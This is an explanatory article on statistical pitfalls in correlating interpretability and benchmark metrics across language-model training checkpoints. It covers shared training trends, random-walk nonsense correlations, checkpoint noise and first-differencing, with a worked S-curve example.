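# Differencing, detrending and restricted time windows for metrics measured across training checkpoints

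## Why metrics measured across training rise together

A neural network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. For a language model, the output is a prediction of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Developers usually save copies of the weights at intervals during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can test it and examine its internals as they would with the finished model. A checkpoint series consists of the values of one metric at successive checkpoints of a single training run.

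Mechanism metrics describe the inside of the model, for instance how strongly its components copy earlier patterns in a text. Capability metrics, such as accuracy on a benchmark, describe what the model can do. Researchers compare the two because a mechanism that produces an ability should develop along with it, and the two series usually do rise together. But in a successful run, the loss (the model's prediction error) falls, test scores climb, and a great many internal quantities drift steadily in one direction, so high correlations between any two of these are easy to find. Many researchers therefore transform the series before correlating them. Whether a transformation helps depends on what the original series consisted of.

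### A fast case and a slow case

The best-known study to pair a mechanism with a capability across training is *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which analysed 34 language models over the course of their training. An attention head is a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token, attends to the token that followed it, and makes that token more likely to come next. After "A B ... A", it promotes "B". The mechanism metric was a prefix matching score, which measures how strongly each head attends to that following token in a repeated sequence of random tokens. The capability metric was an in-context learning score, the difference between the model's loss on the 500th token of a text and its loss on the 50th. This score measures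 how much the model's predictions improve when it has more preceding text.

Both metrics changed abruptly over the same period, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. The gain from context was under 0.15 nats (a unit of log-probability) before this period and stayed at about 0.4 nats after it. Single-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, never showed the jump.

Olsson and colleagues cautioned that this coincidence was limited evidence, because they had only about 15 points in time for their large models and a shared latent variable might have caused both changes. For example, the model might learn at that moment to make its layers work together, which would then enable both induction heads and other sources of in-context learning. Their interventions gave better evidence. When they altered the architecture so that a single layer could express an induction head, one-layer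 models acquired the in-context learning they had previously lacked, and deeper models acquired it earlier. They also removed induction heads from small trained models, which eliminated much of the in-context learning.

Later work complicates this picture but does not overturn it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and the sharp overall jump came from their sum. It also describes induction heads that later turn into heads of another kind, which come to dominate learning from examples in the prompt. So a mechanism and a capability can be linked even if their metrics don't move together for the whole run. The mechanism's metric can decline while the capability the mechanism helped to create survives in other components.

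The slow case comes from BLOOM, a family of multilingual language models whose intermediate checkpoints are public. Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, 2026) asked whether a model uses the same attention heads to make verbs agree with their subjects in different languages. They gave the model a prompt with one subject pronoun, replaced one head's output with its output from a run with another pronoun, and measured how far the swap restored the verb ending that the second pronoun requires. Repeating this for every head gives a map of which heads matter in a given language. They measured the similarity of two languages' agreement circuits as the correlation between their maps, ignoring the sign of each effect.

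This similarity tended to increase across eight checkpoints of a BLOOM model with 1.7 billion parameters, from step 1,000 to step 300,000. Some pairs of languages rose early and then levelled off, while others climbed gradually. The stricter of the two recovery measures, which isolates the contrast between the right ending and the wrong one, gave a noisier series. Gidi and colleagues tracked only the mechanism across these checkpoints. An earlier study of BLOOM checkpoints, *Probing the Emergence of Cross-lingual Alignment during LLM Training* (2024), compared a similar metric with performance on downstream tasks. It found that the neurons encoding linguistic features increasingly overlapped across languages, with some severe drops, and that this overlap correlated highly with downstream performance.

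One would expect that correlation if shared neurons let a model transfer grammar from one language to another, but also if they didn't and the model was simply getting better at everything.

### Four parts of a checkpoint series

It helps to write each metric as a sum:

mechanism metric = a·G + S + F + E

capability metric = b·G + S′ + F′ + E′

G is general training progress, the broad improvement that moves most measurements, and a and b are how strongly each metric follows it. The movement G causes in both metrics is their shared trend. S and S′ are slow components specific to each metric. F and F′ are fast but real movements, such as those caused by a structure that forms within a few checkpoints and lasts. E and E′ are checkpoint noise, variation between nearby checkpoints that reflects no lasting change in the model. Using a limited set of test questions is enough to cause some of this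 noise.

A claim about a mechanism concerns the middle terms of each sum, not G or the noise. The claim that shared circuits help a model transfer grammar between languages is about a link between S and S′, which develop together slowly. The induction-head claim is about F and F′, at least if the checkpoints are far enough apart for the jump to count as fast. With dense enough checkpoints, any jump becomes a slope.

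A correlation of levels, the series as measured, mixes all of this. If the four parts do not overlap and the noise in one metric is independent of the noise in the other, the covariance of the two metrics is

a·b·Var(G) + Cov(S, S′) + Cov(F, F′)

and the first term can swamp the others. Hazratian, Zia and Nguyen (2026), in *TopoGeoScore*, ran into this with a network trained on a graph of research papers. They computed a range of geometric and topological summaries of the network's internal representations and correlated them with test accuracy. One summary correlated with accuracy at 0.96, but at −0.21 once they controlled for the epoch, the number of passes the network had made through its training data. Another fell from 0.94 to 0.21. Hazratian and colleagues put the large raw correlations down to the confounding effect of training progress, and for a tool meant to pick out robust checkpoints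 that is the right worry. It would be a mistake, though, to read the −0.21 as proof that the first summary had no connection with accuracy. Controlling for the epoch takes out general progress and, with it, any slow co-development that happened to follow the same course.

The covariance splits neatly only when S does not overlap with G, but over a single run they nearly always overlap, because both tend to move once, in one direction. We therefore can't tell from the two series alone how much of a slow rise comes from general progress and how much from the mechanism. That information has to come from the loss as a stand-in for G, from other training runs, or from an intervention like the altered architecture of Olsson and colleagues. The fast parts can also be confounded. If models do learn to combine their layers during those few billion tokens, that change is a common cause of F and F′,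 and even perfect removal of the shared trend would not remove its effect.

### Correlation without any connection

Two series can also correlate when they are independent. The statistician Udny Yule described these "nonsense correlations" between time series in 1926, as *Nonsense nonlinear correlations between independent random walks* (2026) recounts. The standard demonstration uses random walks, series in which each value equals the previous value plus a new random step. A random walk has no trend, but once it has risen it tends to stay high for a while. Two independent walks therefore each spend long periods above or below their own average, and these periods often overlap so that the walks are on the same side of their averages, or on opposite sides, for much of the time.

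Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how badly this distorts the usual t test. They generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 values long, and regressed one walk in each pair on the other. At the 5 per cent level, the result should have been significant in about 5 of the 100 pairs, but it was significant in roughly three-quarters of them. The t statistic averaged 4.5 in absolute size, compared with about 0.8 if the test worked. Granger and Newbold calculated that a researcher would need a value of 11.2, instead of the customary 2, to call such a result significant. In a second set of simulations, the rate of false findings was 76 per cent for the walks themselves and 8 per cent for their step-to-step changes. With five unrelated explanatory series instead of one, the rate for the walks themselves reached 96 per cent.

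Economists still teach the lesson with real data. Reed College's *Regression with Stationary Time Series* regresses attendance at American League baseball games on income per head in Botswana, which accounts for 94 per cent of the variance. When the regression uses yearly changes in both series, it accounts for only 0.5 per cent. The two series do have strong trends, so the example combines both problems.

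The persistence that produced these false findings is also present in checkpoint series. The 76 per cent error rate does not carry over to checkpoint studies, because a benchmark score, unlike a random walk, has a ceiling, and training pushes it in a definite direction. Granger and Newbold also simulated a closer case, random walks with independent noise added at every point, which resembles a persistent model state measured with noise. The rate of false findings fell only to 64 per cent in levels, and was again 8 per cent in changes.

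Collecting more points does not make the correlations between unrelated random walks shrink toward zero. Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Nonsense rank correlations between independent random walks*, simulated walks of 100, 500 and 2,000 steps. The standard deviation of the ordinary correlation coefficient was about 0.49 at every length, and at 2,000 steps some 40 per cent of the unrelated pairs had a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5. Rank correlations, which many researchers prefer for curved relationships, did little better. The conventional test on them rejected independence for about 94 per cent of unrelated pairs. Shuffling the observations to build a reference distribution also fails, because it destroys the persistence that produces these large correlations. Xie and Zhu found that, with a threshold suited to random walks, Spearman's rank correlation would have to exceed about 0.81 at 2,000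 steps to be significant at the 5 per cent level, compared with 0.044 under the conventional threshold.

### Why a hundred checkpoints are not a hundred observations

Each checkpoint is trained from the weights of the one before it, so the model's peculiarities, such as a head that formed early or a skill that lags behind, mostly carry over. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) lists this shared history among the limitations of a comparison across ten checkpoints of one run. The standard significance test for a correlation assumes that the data points are independent.

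An approximation that Granger and Newbold take from the statistician Maurice Kendall gives an idea of the damage. Take two unrelated series of n values, and suppose that neighbouring values correlate at p within the first series and at q within the second. The correlation between the two series then has a variance of about

(1 + pq) / (n(1 − pq))

With 100 independent values, the variance is 0.01. With 100 checkpoints and p and q both at 0.9, it is about 0.095, roughly the same as with ten independent values. The formula applies to series that fluctuate around a fixed mean, and the problem is worse for a series that rises once and levels off. Induction heads rise only once per run, however many checkpoints the researcher saves, so a correlation over the whole run depends largely on that one event.

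Repeated runs do provide independent evidence. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, computes each correlation within a run and then counts runs: 90 positive correlations in 90 runs imply, with 95 per cent confidence, that the true share of positive runs is at least 96 per cent. The induction-head result is persuasive largely because the same coincidence recurred in dozens of models. Such replication rules out chance but not general progress, because every run makes some progress, and two metrics that merely follow it will correlate positively in run after run.

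### The S-curve example

A small artificial case makes it possible to follow each treatment exactly. Imagine a run with 100 checkpoints, numbered t = 1 to 100, and a logistic curve

g(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t − 50.5)/10))

The curve is centred in the middle of the run and has a scale of 10 checkpoints. It starts at 0.007, ends at 0.993, and takes about 44 checkpoints to climb from 0.1 to 0.9. The mechanism metric and the capability metric are each g(t) plus noise. The noise has mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, and it is independent across checkpoints and between the two metrics.

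The correlation of the levels follows in a few lines. Let V be the variance of the shared curve over the 100 checkpoints, that is, the average squared distance of g(t) from its mean of 0.5. It comes to 0.151. The two noises are independent, so they add nothing to the covariance, which is simply V. They do add to the variance of each metric, which becomes V plus the noise variance, 0.05² = 0.0025. A correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, and since both metrics have the same variance that product is the variance itself:

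correlation = V / (V + noise variance) = 0.151 / (0.151 + 0.0025) = 0.98

Noise always pulls the correlation toward zero. *Measured or Real?* (2026) describes the same effect in scores for the difficulty of training examples, where the noise comes from differences between training seeds. Here the effect is slight because the curve is so much larger than the noise. The noise's standard deviation would have to reach 0.39, nearly eight times its actual size, to lower the correlation to one half.

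The data in the example fit two explanations equally well. In the first, g(t) is general training progress, the metrics have no other connection, and their correlation of 0.98 is an artefact. In the second, g(t) is a slow co-development in which the mechanism grew over some 40 checkpoints and caused the capability to grow. The checkpoint number correlates with each metric at about 0.97, though it causes neither.

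Researchers treat such series in four main ways. First-differencing replaces each value with its change since the previous checkpoint, and a variant, the long difference, uses the change since a checkpoint several places earlier. Time detrending fits a smooth function of training time to each series and keeps the residuals. Loss-based detrending removes the part of each series that the training or validation loss predicts. Restricting the window discards most of the run and correlates the metrics over the rest, often the stretch where they change fastest.

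## Measuring checkpoint noise before transforming anything

All four treatments remove slow movement but leave much of the checkpoint noise, and first-differencing makes the noise larger. A series that looks smooth before treatment can therefore be mostly noise afterwards. The noise is known in the S-curve example because it is part of the set-up, but in a real study the researcher has to estimate it, preferably before choosing a treatment.

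The noise comes from the limited set of test questions, randomness in prompting and scoring, and jitter in the weights. For each source, it matters whether errors carry over from one checkpoint to the next, because those errors look like slow movement, and whether they affect both metrics, because shared errors look like a link between the mechanism and the capability.

### The choice of test questions

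A benchmark is a sample from all the questions its makers could have asked. If a model answers a share p of N questions correctly, the binomial standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of ARC-Challenge, a test of school science, with 1,165 questions. At 40 per cent accuracy, the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 1165) = 0.014, or 1.4 percentage points. With 100 questions and 50 per cent accuracy, it is 0.05, the noise level in the S-curve example.

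That figure describes how much the score would vary if the researcher drew new questions each time. Checkpoint studies put the same questions to every checkpoint, so if the sample happens to be easy, all the scores are too high together. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two effects. Let pᵢ be the chance that the model, at a given stage of training, answers question i correctly. Then

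p(1 − p) = Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first term on the right is data noise, which comes from the choice of questions, and the second is prediction noise, which comes from answers that could have been either right or wrong. Suppose a model with 40 per cent accuracy on ARC-Challenge always gets 30 per cent of the questions right, always gets 50 per cent wrong, and guesses at even odds on the other 20 per cent. The prediction term is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, which leaves 0.19 for the data term. The corresponding standard errors are 0.7 points for prediction noise, which fluctuates along the training curve, and 1.3 points for data noise, which persists. The curve shows only the fluctuation, and Sida Wang warns against taking a smooth curve as a sign that the score is accurate.

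A constant error doesn't change a correlation across checkpoints, because it shifts the whole series up or down by the same amount. But the error can drift during training. If the sample contains too many chemistry questions and the model learns chemistry late, the measured capability rises too late. Because it still rises smoothly, comparing neighbouring checkpoints won't reveal the error, but a bootstrap can. The researcher draws N questions from the benchmark at random, with replacement, recomputes the entire series on that one draw from the stored answers, and repeats this many times to see how much the curve changes shape. The error also affects the mechanism metric only if the researcher computes that metric on the same texts.

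### Prompts and scoring

Evaluators often pick each token of a model's answer at random according to the model's probabilities, so two evaluations of one checkpoint give different scores. Choosing the worked examples in the prompt at random has a similar effect. These errors are independent across checkpoints if the evaluator samples again each time, and they affect both metrics only if both are computed from the same prompts or outputs. A fixed prompt format is more like a fixed set of questions, because any bias it has can persist through the run. Fixing the random seed is less reliable because, as Sida Wang notes, it reproduces answers only for exactly the same model. Sampling noise nearly disappears in multiple-choice tests that use a fixed prompt and compare the probabilities of the options.

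### Jitter of the weights

Each training step adjusts the weights to fit one batch of text, and a different batch would have adjusted them slightly differently. In *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025) followed seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model's scores in eight of nine task categories kept rising and falling throughout training, and its answers to many individual questions kept switching between right and wrong long after the early phase. Larger models were not consistently steadier than smaller ones.

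One way to isolate the jitter is to branch a run by finishing it several times from the same checkpoint. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports such a test on a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The researchers completed the run three times from a checkpoint at 90 per cent of training, using different data each time. The final models scored 42.7, 43.4 and 43.2 per cent on ARC-Challenge, a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The standard deviation was 0.9 points on a test of common sense and only 0.1 on the average of ten benchmarks.

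Checkpoints a few steps apart share most of their jitter, while distant ones share little. The jitter also affects both metrics, because both depend on the same weights. A batch that briefly disturbs an induction head could lower the prefix matching score and the in-context learning score together. The S-curve example excludes this possibility by making the noise in the two metrics independent. In real data, a fluctuation shared by both metrics may reflect a causal link between mechanism and capability, or a disturbance that affected the whole model.

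### How large the noise is

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) defines a benchmark's noise as the standard deviation of a model's scores over its last n checkpoints, divided by their mean. For models with about a billion parameters, ARC-Challenge accuracy had a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints. If the fluctuations were independent and normally distributed, this range would correspond to a standard deviation of about 0.4 points, well below the binomial figure of 1.4.

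Measuring noise from late checkpoints requires no extra training. To test whether this noise reflects other kinds, Heineman and colleagues trained 20 more models, ten with different initial weights and ten with the data in different orders. Across benchmarks, late-checkpoint noise tracked the variation between initialisations with an R² of 0.82, the variation between data orders with 0.86, and the checkpoint-to-checkpoint noise of the whole run with 0.95. A benchmark with noisy late scores therefore tends to be noisy in the other respects too, though not necessarily by the same amount. These correlations don't show whether a given benchmark is as noisy early in training as late.

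Noise varies greatly between benchmarks. The table shows it as a percentage of the mean score over the final 30 checkpoints (1,000 steps apart) of four OLMo 2 models.

| Benchmark | Content | 1.5B parameters | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | everyday situations | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| TriviaQA | factual questions | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 1.0 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
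| ARC-Challenge | school science | 2.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| HumanEval | programming | 12.4 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 3.7 |
| GSM8K | school mathematics | 15.3 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 2.4 |
| MBPP | programming | 25.1 | 7.5 | 5.7 | 4.7 |

Dividing by the mean makes benchmarks comparable, but it inflates the noise of any model that scores near zero, which is one reason the small model's programming results look so noisy. Percentage points are a better unit for a checkpoint series because its mean changes during the run. At an accuracy of 40 per cent, the 2.1 per cent for ARC-Challenge would be 0.8 points, about twice what the 1.7-point range implies, so published figures are only a rough guide even for models of similar size.

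Adding questions to a benchmark reduces checkpoint noise only up to a point. Heineman and colleagues found that AutoBencher, a machine-written benchmark of over 30,000 questions, was noisier between checkpoints than 300 questions from ARC-Easy, the easier companion of ARC-Challenge. Extra questions average out errors that are independent across questions, but jitter can shift many answers in the same direction.

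### Variation between seeds

A random seed fixes the chance elements of a run, such as the initial weights. Madaan and colleagues trained ten models with 7 billion parameters that differed only in their initial weights. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of the models' scores was 0.80 points, smaller than the binomial standard error of about 1.4. On the 6,511 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the standard deviation was 0.87 points, larger than the binomial standard error of about 0.55. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of fine-tuning, also found that variation between training runs was about twice as large as the usual sampling error. The binomial formula may therefore overstate or understate the noise that training adds.

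The main public resource for such comparisons is *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), a set of language models made by repeating the training runs of the older Pythia models. It has five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. Accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, but individual answers agreed less well. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between two seeds reached about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled at about 0.5. Two of the ten runs at the largest size were outliers, with sudden spikes in loss and drops in accuracy. A researcher with only one run can't know whether it is such an outlier.

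A run that stays two points ahead of the others throughout training adds to the variation between seeds but not to checkpoint noise. Several seeds do provide a check on timing, because a rise that recurs at the same point in each run is unlikely to be jitter. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that attend to the preceding token in the smallest of these models and found that they emerged at roughly similar checkpoints in every seed.

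PolyPythias also gives a reason to expect that noise changes during training. Van der Wal and colleagues measured how far the model's internal representations of linguistic features moved between successive checkpoints. The movement grew until about step 1,000, held steady until about step 10,000 and then declined, roughly in line with the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight adjustment. Some of that movement is real learning, but jitter should also shrink as the learning rate falls. But Madaan and colleagues found that the spread between seeds stayed fairly constant as scores rose, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes the same constancy when it pools ten PolyPythias checkpoints to estimate the noise on individual questions. Because the evidence is mixed, a researcher should measure the noise in more than one phase of training.

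### Noise in the mechanism metric

Researchers rarely put error bars on mechanism metrics, though these too are estimates from a finite set of inputs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, examined methods that find a model's circuits, the sets of connected components behind a particular behaviour. These methods score each connection by altering its signal and measuring the effect on the output, either exactly or approximately. The exact scores varied widely between inputs of the same kind. Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search on each of 100 bootstrap samples of the inputs, and the resulting circuits often differed greatly.

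Simpler measures are steadier but not exact. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), 77 to 87 per cent of attention heads kept the same role label across different draws of inputs. The noise also depends on the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) describes a control experiment that disabled randomly chosen heads and then ran an induction test. In Pythia 1B, the first draw of heads gave a score of 36 per cent, while eight further draws averaged 8 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8.2 points. In OLMo 1B, a model of about the same size, the standard deviation was 0.4 points. Running the control only once on each model would not have revealed this difference in noise.

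### A procedure for measuring the noise

The following steps need only the saved checkpoints and some extra evaluation.

1. Evaluate one checkpoint several times, with fresh prompts and fresh random draws. The spread is the scoring noise. If the draws are independent for each question, compute the variance of the answers question by question, average it, and divide by the number of questions. In an example with 100 questions and five repetitions, Sida Wang found the variance of this estimate to be about 500 times smaller than that of an estimate from the five total scores.
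2. Compare close neighbours. For every three successive, equally spaced checkpoints, subtract the average of the outer two scores from the middle one. This cancels any straight-line trend. If the noise is independent with variance σ², the result has a variance of 1.5σ², so square the deviations, average them and divide by 1.5.
3. Do this separately for the early and the late part of the run, and for any stretch in which the learning rate changes sharply.
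4. Repeat the first three steps for the mechanism metric, with new samples of inputs in the first. Then correlate the neighbour deviations of the two metrics. If the correlation is clearly different from zero, the metrics share noise or have a fast real link.
5. Divide the real change expected from one checkpoint to the next by the noise. A rough value for the change is the total rise divided by the number of intervals it takes.

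The second step replaces the plain standard deviation over a stretch of checkpoints because that measure counts real growth as noise. A noiseless score that rises by 0.01 per checkpoint has a standard deviation of 0.088 over 30 checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* uses the plain standard deviation late in training, when curves are usually flat enough for it to work. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), which studies tools for splitting a model's internal activity into separate features, has the same problem with growth. It divides the variance of each benchmark score into differences between kinds of tool, differences between seeds, and "snapshot wiggle" within a run, and the wiggle includes any steady improvement.

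Comparing neighbouring checkpoints underestimates the noise if they share jitter, and overestimates it if a real jump falls between them. Denser checkpoints around a suspected jump, or a branched run, can show whether it is real.

The estimate also needs a fair number of checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues drew random subsets from 30 late checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model. For ARC-Challenge, the noise in a subset was within 20 per cent of the noise across all 30 in 44 per cent of draws with five checkpoints, 70 per cent with ten and 98 per cent with twenty. The last figure overstates how reliable twenty checkpoints are, because those twenty are also among the 30 they are compared with. With twenty independent, normally distributed values, the estimate would be within 20 per cent of the true noise about 78 per cent of the time.

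In the S-curve example, the curve rises by about 0.01 per checkpoint on average and by 0.025 at its steepest. The noise is 0.05, so even the largest rise between adjacent checkpoints is only half the noise. The full rise, from about 0 to 1, is about twenty times the noise. The levels therefore show the overall rise clearly but give almost no information about any single step.

### What averaging and merging gain and cost

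If the noise is too large, the simplest remedy is to average the scores of neighbouring checkpoints. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether language models benefit from first training on artificial sequences. On BLiMP, a grammar benchmark, the apparent effect changed sign in 6 of 12 comparisons when an average over several checkpoints replaced the last checkpoint's score. In one case, a gain of 2.93 points became a loss of 0.28. No comparison changed sign on the average of the downstream tasks.

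Another remedy is to average the weights. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *MaP*, divide instability into a parameter part, which is the jitter of the weights, and an evaluation part, which is the randomness of scoring. Against the first they merge checkpoints: they average the weights of the last N checkpoints and evaluate the resulting model, while training continues from the unmerged weights. If the jitter in each checkpoint has variance Σ and the average correlation between checkpoints is ρ, the merged weights have a jitter variance of

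(Σ / N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Averaging five checkpoints leaves 20 per cent of the noise variance if their noise is independent, and 44 per cent if each pair has a correlation of 0.3. Wang, Tian and colleagues argue from theory that checkpoints billions of tokens apart are close to independent.

The gain was measured with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that equals 1 if every later checkpoint scores higher than every earlier one. Merging five checkpoints raised the average τ over four mathematics and programming benchmarks from 0.64 to 0.79 in a 1-billion-parameter model, and from 0.65 to 0.73 in an 8-billion-parameter model. In another comparison, with checkpoints 12.5 billion tokens apart, merging four helped on 13 of 14 benchmarks. Merging more checkpoints can lower τ. On CMATH, a Chinese mathematics test, τ was 0.22 without merging, 0.70 with four checkpoints and 0.25 with twelve.

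A higher τ is imperfect evidence of less noise. Smoothing tends to raise τ for any drifting series, and real declines lower it, such as those of induction heads that later turn into something else.

To reduce the effect of randomness in scoring, Wang, Tian and colleagues sample several answers and use Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. With 16 answers per question and k = 16, τ on GSM8K was 0.72, compared with 0.50 for the average accuracy of single answers. But Pass@k measures a different capability, and it isn't always less noisy. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem, the score for a single answer has a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.048. At least one of 16 answers is correct 56 per cent of the time, so Pass@16 has a variance of 0.25, whereas the average score of the 16 answers has a variance of 0.003.

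Averaging scores or weights over checkpoints reduces time resolution. A moving average of five scores spreads a sudden jump over five checkpoints, and if it uses only past checkpoints, it delays a steady rise by two intervals. Applying it to only one metric would make the mechanism seem to change before or after the capability. Merged weights also include earlier checkpoints, though Wang, Tian and colleagues report that the merged model scored higher than its checkpoints did on average. The merged model never existed during training, so the researcher must measure both metrics on it. Overlapping averages add no independent observations, because neighbouring values share most of their checkpoints.

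Averaging over separate blocks avoids the overlap. In the S-curve example, blocks of five turn 100 checkpoints into 20 points and reduce the noise from 0.05 to 0.022. At its steepest, the curve rises by about 0.12 from one block to the next, more than five times the noise. Blocks of five suit a rise that takes 44 checkpoints, but the induction-head transition, for which Olsson and colleagues had about 15 points per large model, would be lost within one or two blocks.

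Evaluators can reduce noise without losing time resolution by using a smoother capability metric, such as the probability the model gives to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers. When Heineman and colleagues did this for 1-billion-parameter models, the ratio of the spread between models to the noise rose from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP and from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K. But in the 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues, the probability-based score for GSM8K followed the course of training less steadily than accuracy did, with a rank correlation of 0.30 compared with 0.74 for accuracy.

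## First-differencing and the noise it amplifies

First-differencing needs no model of the trend, which is much of its appeal. The researcher computes the first differences of both metrics,

Δx(t) = x(t) − x(t − 1)

and correlates them. The correlation is positive if the two metrics tend to make their larger gains between the same pairs of neighbouring checkpoints. That is a much narrower condition than rising together over a whole run, and a mechanism can build up a capability without meeting it.

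### Four simple series

A constant disappears, and so does any error that is the same at every checkpoint.

First-differencing turns a linear trend into a constant. A metric that rises by 0.01 per checkpoint has the same difference of 0.01 every time, and because a correlation uses only departures from the mean, this rise contributes nothing to it. Suppose two metrics both climb in a straight line from 0 to 1 over 100 checkpoints, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.05. Their levels correlate at about 0.97, but their first differences have an expected correlation of zero, and neither more checkpoints nor less noise would change that. The expected correlation is zero whether general progress drove both metrics or the mechanism produced the capability at a steady rate.

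A random walk becomes the series of its own random steps.

First-differencing turns the S-curve in the example into a low hump, because g(t) rises by less than 0.001 per checkpoint at either end of the run and by 0.025 in the middle. Both differenced metrics contain this hump, so they remain somewhat correlated, but only because the pace of the rise varies.

### The case for differencing

First-differencing works best on random walks. The steps of two unrelated walks are independent of each other and of their own past, so the usual tests become valid again. *A comment on 'resolving spurious regressions and serially correlated errors'* (Ventosa-Santaulària, Vera-Valdés and Martínez-Olmos, 2016) proves that when the changes in one random walk are regressed on the changes in an unrelated one, the t statistic approaches its textbook distribution as the series get longer. *Nonsense nonlinear correlations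 between independent random walks* measures the relationship between unrelated walks, and then between their steps, using distance correlation, a measure between 0 and 1 that also detects curved relationships. The average for the walks was 0.50 at both 100 and 5,000 points, while the average for the steps fell from 0.17 at 100 points to 0.025 at 5,000.

Differencing is less reliable when both series change pace at the same moment. Ventosa-Santaulària and colleagues also simulated pairs of unrelated series, each a random walk along a straight trend whose slope changed halfway through. A t test at the 5 per cent level found a link in practically every pair before differencing and in 30 to 35 per cent of pairs after it. Differencing turns the change of slope into a step, which occurs at the same point in both series. The error rate was slightly higher with 1,000 points than with 100. Training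 runs can have similar breaks, for example when developers change the data mixture or start to lower the learning rate. In another simulation, the changes from one point to the next were persistent, so that a large rise tended to follow a large rise, and the test found a link in about 26 per cent of unrelated pairs after differencing.

### What happens to the noise

Let the noise at each checkpoint have variance σ², and let ρ be its correlation between neighbouring checkpoints. The variance of the change in noise is then

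σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

If the noise at neighbouring checkpoints is independent, its correlation ρ is zero and differencing doubles the noise variance. The variance stays the same at ρ = 0.5 and shrinks only when ρ is higher. Differencing therefore largely cancels errors that drift slowly, such as those from a fixed but unbalanced set of questions, but it does not cancel sampling noise in the answers.

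Differencing also turns independent noise into noise that is negatively correlated between successive changes. If one checkpoint scores too high by chance, the change leading up to it is too large and the change after it is too small. If the noise at each checkpoint has variance σ², the noise in two successive changes has covariance −σ², because they share one error with opposite signs. The noise in each change has variance 2σ², so the correlation is −0.5.

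The lag-one correlation of a differenced series (the correlation between each change and the next) is a convenient check for noise. A value near −0.5 suggests that the changes are mostly noise. A random walk would give a value near zero, and a clearly positive value suggests smooth movement. If late benchmark scores fluctuate independently around a stable value, as Heineman and colleagues assume when they estimate noise, the changes between successive scores should have a lag-one correlation close to −0.5.

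The weights also show some of this tendency to reverse. In *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics*, Wang, Tang and Qi (2026) compared the direction each weight of a Pythia model moved between two checkpoints with the direction of its net movement over the next five. If weights moved in random steps, the directions would agree half the time. If weights only jittered independently around fixed values, the directions would agree a third of the time, because agreement requires the second of three random values to lie between the first and third. In the smallest Pythia model, agreement for the main weight matrices fell below one half early in training and stayed there. Much of the movement between neighbouring checkpoints was therefore temporary, although rounding in the saved weights could account for part of the reversal.

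Any series can be written as a sum of waves, which makes it possible to see how differencing treats fast and slow movement in general. Suppose that a wave has frequency ω, in radians per checkpoint. Subtracting a copy of the wave shifted by one checkpoint leaves a wave of the same frequency, with its amplitude multiplied by 2 sin(ω/2). Its variance is multiplied by the square of that, which equals

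2(1 − cos ω)

This factor is called the gain of the filter. It is 4 for a series that alternates up and down at every checkpoint, 1 for a wave that repeats every six checkpoints, and 0.004 for a wave that repeats every 100. In a 100-checkpoint run, first-differencing therefore raises the weight of the fastest possible movement about a thousandfold relative to a wave that spans the whole run.

### The S-curve example after differencing

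In levels, the curve had a variance of 0.151 and the noise a variance of 0.0025. The changes in the curve have a variance of only 0.00007, while the variance of the noise has doubled to 0.005. The expected correlation between the first differences of the two metrics is therefore

0.00007 / (0.00007 + 0.005) = 0.014

or about 0.01, compared with 0.98 before.

How far an observed correlation might stray from this value depends on the autocorrelations of the two series, that is, each series' correlation with its own earlier values. The usual approximation goes back to the statistician Maurice Bartlett, and *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* reviews several versions of it. For two unrelated series of n values, with autocorrelations r(k) and r′(k) at a distance of k places, the correlation has a variance of about

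(1/n) × [1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/n) r(k) r′(k)]

where the sum runs over k from 1 to n − 1. Here n is 99, and the only sizeable autocorrelation is the −0.5 between successive changes, which enters as a product of 0.25. The variance is about 1.5/99, and the standard error is 0.12.

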